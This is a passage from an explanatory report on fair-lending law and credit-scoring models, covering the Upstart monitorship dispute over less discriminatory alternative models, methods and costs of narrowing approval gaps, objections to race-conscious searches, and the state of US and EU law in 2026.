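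There was reason to doubt the existing model. It and both alternatives overestimated defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018, with Model 4 overestimating them the least. All three were also trained only on data from applicants Upstart had approved.

The monitors next looked at default alone. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did, so its extra error presumably came mostly from predicting early repayment. This weakens the objection that Model 2 would approve people who could not repay. The objection is stronger against Model 4, which wrongly flagged fewer reliable borrowers but missed more borrowers who later defaulted.

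In another experiment, the monitors tested whether a difference in accuracy between two models would hold on later loans. They trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, its error was 0.4 points higher, and it did better on two of five subsets.

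This is evidence that small differences in a development test can disappear in practice, but it comes from a single quarter. The monitors had also chosen the alternative's variables using loans made through early 2021, including the loans in the later test. That may have given the alternative an advantage, though the monitors said the direction of the effect was unclear.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitors had finished, so they did not recommend Model 2, although they said they probably would have otherwise. They asked Upstart to search for alternatives whenever it updated its model and to adopt any that fell within the existing model's likely range.

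### The impasse

The monitors and Upstart could not agree on how to compare an alternative model's performance with the existing model's. Relman Colfax explains in its final report that the monitors compared the alternative with the range of the existing model's performance, whereas Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly.

Suppose Upstart's model has an average score of 0.700, with a likely range of 0.690 to 0.710, on a scale where higher is better. Suppose also that an alternative model has a smaller approval gap and an average score of 0.695. The table shows how each model might do on five sets of loans.

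| Set of loans | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.668 | −0.004 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.680 | −0.006 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.695 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.708 | −0.006 |
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.724 | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.700 | 0.695 | −0.005 |

The monitors would presume that the alternative model is good enough, because its score of 0.695 lies between 0.690 and 0.710. When Upstart chose the existing model, it accepted that the model might score 0.695, so it can hardly say that another model with that score fails to meet its needs.

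Upstart would reject the alternative because it does worse on every set. Both models do poorly on set 1 and well on set 5, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each set removes that shared variation. The difference has a standard error of only about 0.0004, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate on loans like these. If the alternative had done much better on some sets and much worse on others, Upstart might have found no reliable difference with this method and accepted it.

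Upstart has the better method for determining which model is more accurate. The monitors' main reply was that a statistically reliable difference can still be too small to matter. They pointed out that some lenders accept a fall of up to 5% in a standard measure of accuracy. Developers also tune an existing model to do as well as possible on its chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score at least a little lower. If a lender adopts only alternatives that are just as accurate, it will rarely adopt any, and the monitors warned that an elaborate search could become "window-dressing".

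Upstart replied that, unlike other lenders, it sells predictions to banks and investors, who can take their money elsewhere if loans do worse than promised. Model 2 would have brought Upstart more fees, because more applicants would have accepted loans, but Upstart's partners would have borne any losses. The company's practice supports its claim that small differences matter. It will usually replace a model for an improvement of as little as 1 point on its error measure, and Model 2 was 4.8 points worse.

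The monitors' range also has a weakness as a measure of what a lender can afford, because its width depends on how much the test results vary and how many tests there are, not on how much money the lender would lose. A small lender with noisy results would have to accept a large loss of accuracy, while a big lender with precise results would have to accept almost none. A limit based on expected profit would measure what the lender can afford more directly, but the lender would need a profit estimate that doesn't assume its existing model is always right.

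Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, since no court had decided how close an alternative model's accuracy must be to the original's. The firm considered it at least as important that a court might rule against Upstart.

### What Upstart offered and changed

Upstart proposed its own method for finding less discriminatory models, called adversarial debiasing. A second model detects differences between groups in the first model's results, and training uses this feedback to adjust the first model to reduce those differences while keeping it accurate. This can change how the model uses each variable, whereas the monitors' method mainly removed variables. Upstart said its approach could narrow gaps substantially, but the monitors did not verify this.

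Upstart planned to use the new technique when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80, or when there was a large gap and the model overestimated the group's risk. Otherwise, it would keep using a simpler search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90 because of operating costs. The monitors recommended the new technique for any ratio below 0.90. Because the ratio for Black applicants is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the gap that started the dispute would have been large enough to trigger the technique's use.

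Upstart also suggested a special purpose credit program, the legal exception that Meursault and colleagues considered for separate cut-offs. The program would use census tracts to identify disadvantaged applicants and offer them lower interest rates, which could also bring some refused applicants under a bank's maximum rate. Each partner bank would decide whether to take part. But the program would not help Black applicants who lived outside those tracts or whose bank opted out, and it would not change the underlying model. The monitors and the two groups decided not to collaborate on the program or endorse it, but expressed no view on its merits.

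Apart from the accuracy standard, Upstart adopted nearly everything the monitors recommended. It improved the tests for unequal effects that it ran before every model update, accepted 0.90 as the threshold for seeking alternatives, and began testing its variables for proxies as the monitors had. It also agreed to reject alternatives that would create large new gaps for other groups.

These changes make it more likely that Upstart will notice a gap, but the accuracy standard determines whether Upstart acts on it. Under the standard Upstart kept, a version like Model 2 would fail if tests reliably showed even a small loss of accuracy. Upstart's duty to follow the monitors' recommendations and the two groups' promise not to sue both ended with the agreement.

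## Whether lenders should have to use an equally good model with smaller gaps

Upstart and its monitors disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller approval gap. Any lender that builds its own model faces the same choice, because one set of loan records can usually be used to build many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of which will refuse fewer Black applicants than others.

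### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay a loan. Two models each decide correctly for 180 of the 200 people, wrongly refusing 10 and wrongly approving 10, but they make mistakes on different people.

| Model | Wrongly refused (A, B) | Wrongly approved (A, B) | Approved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 86, 74 |
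| Second | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 80, 80 |

Two credit-scoring models can both be 90% accurate even if one has a 12-percentage-point gap in approval rates between borrower groups and the other has none. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises because loan records are a limited sample, so a different random starting point or choice of settings can produce a model that fits equally well but makes different mistakes.

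Many of the applicants whom such models treat differently are close to the cut-off, where approving or refusing them makes little difference to the lender's profit. Meursault and colleagues assumed that a lender gains one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default, so it breaks even at a default probability of 20%. Suppose a lender has 5,000 applicants in each group and approves 8,000 people, whose average default probability is 8%, for a profit of 4,800 units. If it then refuses 100 people in group A with a 19.5% default probability and approves 100 in group B with 20.5%, the approval gap shrinks by 4 percentage points and the lender loses 5 units, or 0.1% of its profit.

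The cost rises as the lender moves away from the cut-off. Replacing people who have a 10% default probability with people who have a 30% probability would cost 20 times as much per person. Even the cheaper swap loses some profit, so a lender that already made perfect use of its data could not narrow the gap for free. Free improvements are possible only because real models use the data imperfectly.

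### How lenders search for another model

The simplest way to search for an alternative model is to remove or limit variables and retrain, as Upstart's monitors did. A lender can also retune the model, for example by changing the number or depth of its trees. With either approach, the lender learns the size of the gap only after training.

A penalty makes the gap part of what training minimizes. An ordinary model minimizes its average prediction error, L. A penalized model minimizes

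L + λ × |gap|

where λ is a number that the lender chooses. The gap here is usually the difference between the groups' average predictions. Approval rates are awkward to use because a small change in the model's weights often moves nobody across the cut-off, which gives the training program no direction in which to improve.

The search then has four steps:

1. Train the model with λ at zero, and record its error and approval gap on loans held out from training.
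2. Raise λ a little at a time, retraining at each value.
3. Discard any model whose error on the held-out loans exceeds the lender's limit, and choose the one with the smallest approval gap from the rest.
4. Check the chosen model on a third set of loans that played no part in training or selection.

Three hypothetical candidates show how λ affects the choice. Training prefers the candidate with the lowest total.

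| Candidate | Error | Gap | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.315 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.303 | 0.10 | 0.303 | 0.313 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.04 | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.335 |

Moving from candidate 1 to candidate 2 closes a third of the gap and raises the error by 1%. Moving to candidate 3 raises the error by another 4%. No statistical rule determines the right λ, so the lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The lender needs recorded or inferred race to train the model, but the finished model does not use race to score anyone.

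Upstart proposed adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict each borrower's group from the first model's predictions. The formula then uses the second model's success in place of the gap. This can catch differences that an average misses, such as a group whose predictions are unusually spread out, but training two opposed models together is harder to control.

An exact search is possible for linear scorecards. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes a method from Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) that uses an optimization program to look for a fairer scorecard while limiting both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. If the program runs to completion, it can also prove that no permitted scorecard does better on those data, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for large flexible models.

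### What smaller gaps cost in tests

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a 2023 study by the nonprofit research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, compared ways of searching for fairer consumer-credit models. Automated searches offered better combinations of accuracy and fairness than dropping a few suspect variables, partly because a flexible model can recover much of a deleted variable's information from the others.

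Laufer and colleagues tested a much cruder search. They retrained a model up to 100 times, either on random resamples of the same data or with a new random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. They picked the version with the smallest gap on a separate evaluation set, then tested that version on fresh data. They used two datasets, Adult, for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit, for predicting creditworthiness.

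The table compares the results for Adult with those of the average candidate. Utility is the share of qualified people the model selects minus a weighted share of the unqualified people it selects.

| Model and search | Change in selection gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic model, resampled | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
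| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 point | +0.012 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 |

The random forest became both slightly fairer and slightly more useful, which suggests that narrowing a gap does not always make a model less useful. But a lender that had already tuned its model would start from a better model than the average candidate, so it might see no gain in utility.

The search produced no reliable improvement on German Credit, a much smaller dataset with almost no gap to begin with. The model it selected had the smallest gap on the test data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for picking one of the 100 models at random.

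In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) applied a penalty to a different gap, the difference between groups in how much refused applicants would have to change to win approval, for example by raising income or paying down debt. An applicant who needs $200 more income and one who needs $400 more both count as refusals in an approval rate, but the second is further from getting a loan. In mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes than refused men even when the model met standard fairness tests.

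Penalizing this difference cut it by more than half, changed predictions modestly, and left the lender's expected losses broadly stable. Fang and colleagues also tried a version that accounts for how a change in one fact, such as income, affects others, such as the debt ratio. This version cut the difference by more than 90%, but predictions worsened more and losses rose. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell under both versions but stayed positive.

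These tests consistently show that removing the first part of a gap often reduces a model's performance only slightly, while removing the rest reduces it more. They don't establish a typical loss, because the loss depends on the lender's data, its starting model and the gap it measures.

### What no search can guarantee

Laufer and colleagues proved that when groups default at different rates, narrowing the approval gap necessarily reduces accuracy only if the model is already very accurate. One way to illustrate their proof is to score each model on the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, so that a perfect model scores 1.

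If 90 of 100 people in group A and 70 of 100 in group B would repay, a perfect model has an approval gap of 20 points. The best rule with no gap refuses 20 repayers in group A, so it approves 140 of the 160 repayers and no defaulters. Its score, the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved, is 0.875. A rule with no gap can therefore match any model that scores 0.875 or less. Real credit models score far below that. Albanesi and Vamossy's model has an AUC of 0.906, which would give a best possible score of about 0.65 if predictions for repayers and defaulters followed bell curves of equal width.

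But the rule in this example relies on knowing who will repay. The proof shows that a fairer model of equal accuracy is mathematically possible. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show a lender could build one from the information it has.

They also showed that finding the least discriminatory model belongs to a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. A lender with full information about its applicants could still get very close to that model in a reasonable time. If the law counted only alternatives with a meaningfully smaller gap, the difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model would be a weak reason not to look for a better one.

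Limited data are a more serious obstacle. Someone suing a lender could propose a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old records, and everyone in its recent applications. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap on the new data, but it would be useless for judging new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can *reasonably be expected* to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to consider both a proposed model's test results and whether the model was too complex to trust.

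Hindsight creates a similar problem. If two models look identical during development, the lender may pick one arbitrarily, and a year of applications might then reveal that the other has the smaller gap. That finding is a good reason to switch models but a weak reason to blame the lender for its original choice.

Luck can also make a search look more successful than it was. If 100 models have the same true gap and each measurement is typically off by 1 percentage point, the model with the smallest measured gap will appear about 2.5 points better than average. The final check therefore needs loans that weren't used in the search. In the Adult tests, the random forest that the search selected had the smallest gap on new data in only 30% to 37% of trials. A lender that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves fairer, so Laufer and colleagues warn against penalizing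 lenders for considering and rejecting such a model.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test of whether any alternative model is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The test assumes that no such model exists unless there is clear evidence of one, which favors the lender when the data are noisy.

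### A duty to search, and how close is close enough

The argument for requiring lenders to search for models with smaller gaps starts with the case where two models serve the lender equally well. The lender then has no business reason to use the one that refuses more Black applicants who would repay. Those refusals do real harm, and retraining a model 100 times to look for an alternative is a small expense by comparison.

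The lender is also the only party that can easily search for such a model. In American employment law, which uses a similar three-step test, the person suing must show that an alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that straightforward searches require the trained model or much of its training data, and that methods without such access usually assume a few simple variables. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that the company should therefore have to make a reasonable search itself.

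Two models rarely perform exactly equally well, so a workable duty to use the one with smaller gaps needs a tolerance. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have variously asked for alternatives that are "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or that serve the same purpose. In practice, some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the existing model on their chosen measure. Others accept one within the existing model's range of uncertainty, or one that performs better than an earlier version of the lender's system.

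A limit on expected losses would be easier to defend than a limit on accuracy, because the same drop in accuracy can cost a lender very different amounts. A tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy allows 1,000 extra mistakes on 100,000 applications. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $2,000, those mistakes cost the lender $500,000 when they are all refusals of people who would have repaid, and $2 million when they are all loans to people who default.

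Upstart and others would require lenders to switch models only when the switch doesn't reduce accuracy. Any loss of accuracy harms investors, other borrowers who pay higher prices, or people who receive loans they can't repay. Under this rule, courts also wouldn't have to decide how much profit a smaller gap is worth, and lenders would know in advance whether they comply.

The weakness of this position is that the existing model's lead may be partly luck. A lender that chose the most accurate of many candidate models has probably overestimated that model's accuracy, for the same reason that the smallest of 100 measured gaps is misleading. A fair comparison would test both models on loans that played no part in choosing either one. If the existing model still leads, switching would reduce accuracy, and the dispute is then about whether the lender should have to accept that loss.

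### The objection to searching by race

Opponents of any such duty argue that a gap alone doesn't show that a lender did anything wrong. Groups may differ in how often they default, and evidence from Bakker and colleagues suggests that scores understate the difference in default rates between Black and White borrowers. An industry group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers and drop rules that needlessly exclude them.

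They also object that the search is race-conscious. A lender that chooses between models by their racial gaps has to estimate applicants' race and let those estimates affect which model it chooses. In the earlier swap, 100 people in group A lost their loans to people who were slightly riskier. The CFPB expressed concern in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that disparate-impact liability could push lenders to consider protected traits when they design their policies, and could discourage cheaper or more innovative methods. One policy group called the result racial balancing, which the Supreme Court has condemned.

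Supporters of disparate impact replied that the CFPB gave no example of lenders doing this. They added that credit, unlike a college class, has no fixed number of places. The lender in the example could approve the extra 100 people in group B and keep the 100 in group A, at a cost of 2.5 units. That answer works for a lender with money to spare, but less well for one that has reached its limit on funding or risk.

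The strength of the objection depends on the method. With random retraining, the lender uses race only to choose among the candidate models, not to build them. The same formula applies to every applicant, and the lender could have ended up with it by chance. Training with a penalty or an adversary changes the formula itself in order to change racial outcomes, so it is harder to distinguish from using race directly.

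### Letting the model use race

Some researchers think trying to keep models blind to race, as US law requires, is a mistake. Long credit histories might predict repayment in group A but not in group B, where many reliable people start borrowing late. A blind model would then give history length the same intermediate weight for everyone, underrating reliable people in group B who have short histories. A model that uses each applicant's group can apply the right weight for each group.

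The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues more broadly in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that rules about inputs made sense when a loan officer weighed a few facts, but that a model with hundreds of variables can recover much of the information those rules exclude. Gillis would have regulators test the results of lending models instead of relying on lists of their inputs.

*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) criticizes methods that use a protected trait in training but not in scoring. A model that must narrow a racial gap without using race as an input has to rely on variables that correlate with race. If store cards are more common in group B, training might produce a model that favors people who have one, even though having a card doesn't predict repayment. This would help cardholders in group A but not members of group B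 without a card. Adjusting openly for group membership would be more accurate and would avoid such arbitrary effects within each group.

Improving accuracy is a better argument for using race in a credit model than narrowing gaps between groups. In the simulation by Coots and colleagues, adding race and sex calibrated the model for every group but reduced approvals for Black applicants. Blattner and Nelson, though, found that separate models for minority applicants barely changed accuracy. Anyone who wants to include race to improve calibration would have to accept the correction even when it reduces approvals for a disadvantaged group.

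### Whether extra loans help the people who get them

All these positions treat an approval as a benefit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) questioned that assumption in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They modeled what happens to a borrower's credit score after the loan, and in one simulation assumed that it rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 if the borrower defaults. The expected change is

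75(1 − p) − 150p = 75 − 225p

which is positive only when the default probability is below one in three.

With the payoffs used earlier, the lender would stop lending at a 20% default probability. Between 20% and 33%, loans lose the lender money on average but raise borrowers' scores on average. People with a 25% default probability gain about 19 points on average. Above 33%, both sides lose on average, and people with a 40% default probability lose an average of 15 points.

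A lender required to approve the same share of every group might have to lend to people above that limit, which could lower the disadvantaged group's scores. Liu and colleagues proved that equalizing approval rates among people who would repay can also do harm. The separate cut-offs that Meursault and colleagues tested carried this risk because they led to more defaults in lower-income neighborhoods.

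The danger is smaller when a lender switches between equally accurate models. If the new model narrows the gap by identifying reliable people the old one missed, most of the extra borrowers will repay. Default rates among the newly approved would show whether that happened. The calculation also leaves out what the loan was for. A car loan that lets someone take a better job may be worth a lower credit score, and a debt collector's lawsuit can do more damage than the drop in score reflects.

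### The law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it US federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. By spring 2026, the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published its final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". It now states that the act does not recognize this test. Disparate treatment remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking variable as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The amendments took effect on July 21, so Regulation B no longer supports a duty to adopt a less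 discriminatory model.

The rule also limits special purpose credit programs, the exception that Meursault and colleagues had hoped to use to test separate cut-offs. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, and their other programs must meet further conditions. A program based on neighborhood income is still possible in principle.

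The legal dispute is about the wording of the 1974 act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB argues that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims where a law refers to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but the 1974 act has no such phrase.

Opponents point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on home lending has no such phrase either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained that part of its ruling, and that nearby language about effects could be the basis for it. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report in which lawmakers told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that the credit act allows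 disparate-impact claims, and two other appeals courts have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations, including BLDS, a statistical firm that worked on the Upstart monitoring, sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case and that both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second suit in that state on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

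Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the 2015 decision interprets the statute itself and an agency can't overrule it. The act doesn't cover credit cards, car loans or most personal loans, so the main remaining source of disparate-impact liability for them is state law. Massachusetts used its own powers to obtain the Earnest settlement, and New Jersey issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025. Because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply, industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their results.

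The European Union regulates how lenders build and test their models but does not require them to adopt the fairest of several accurate ones. As adopted in 2024, its AI Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use and requires developers of such systems to examine their data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. It also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.
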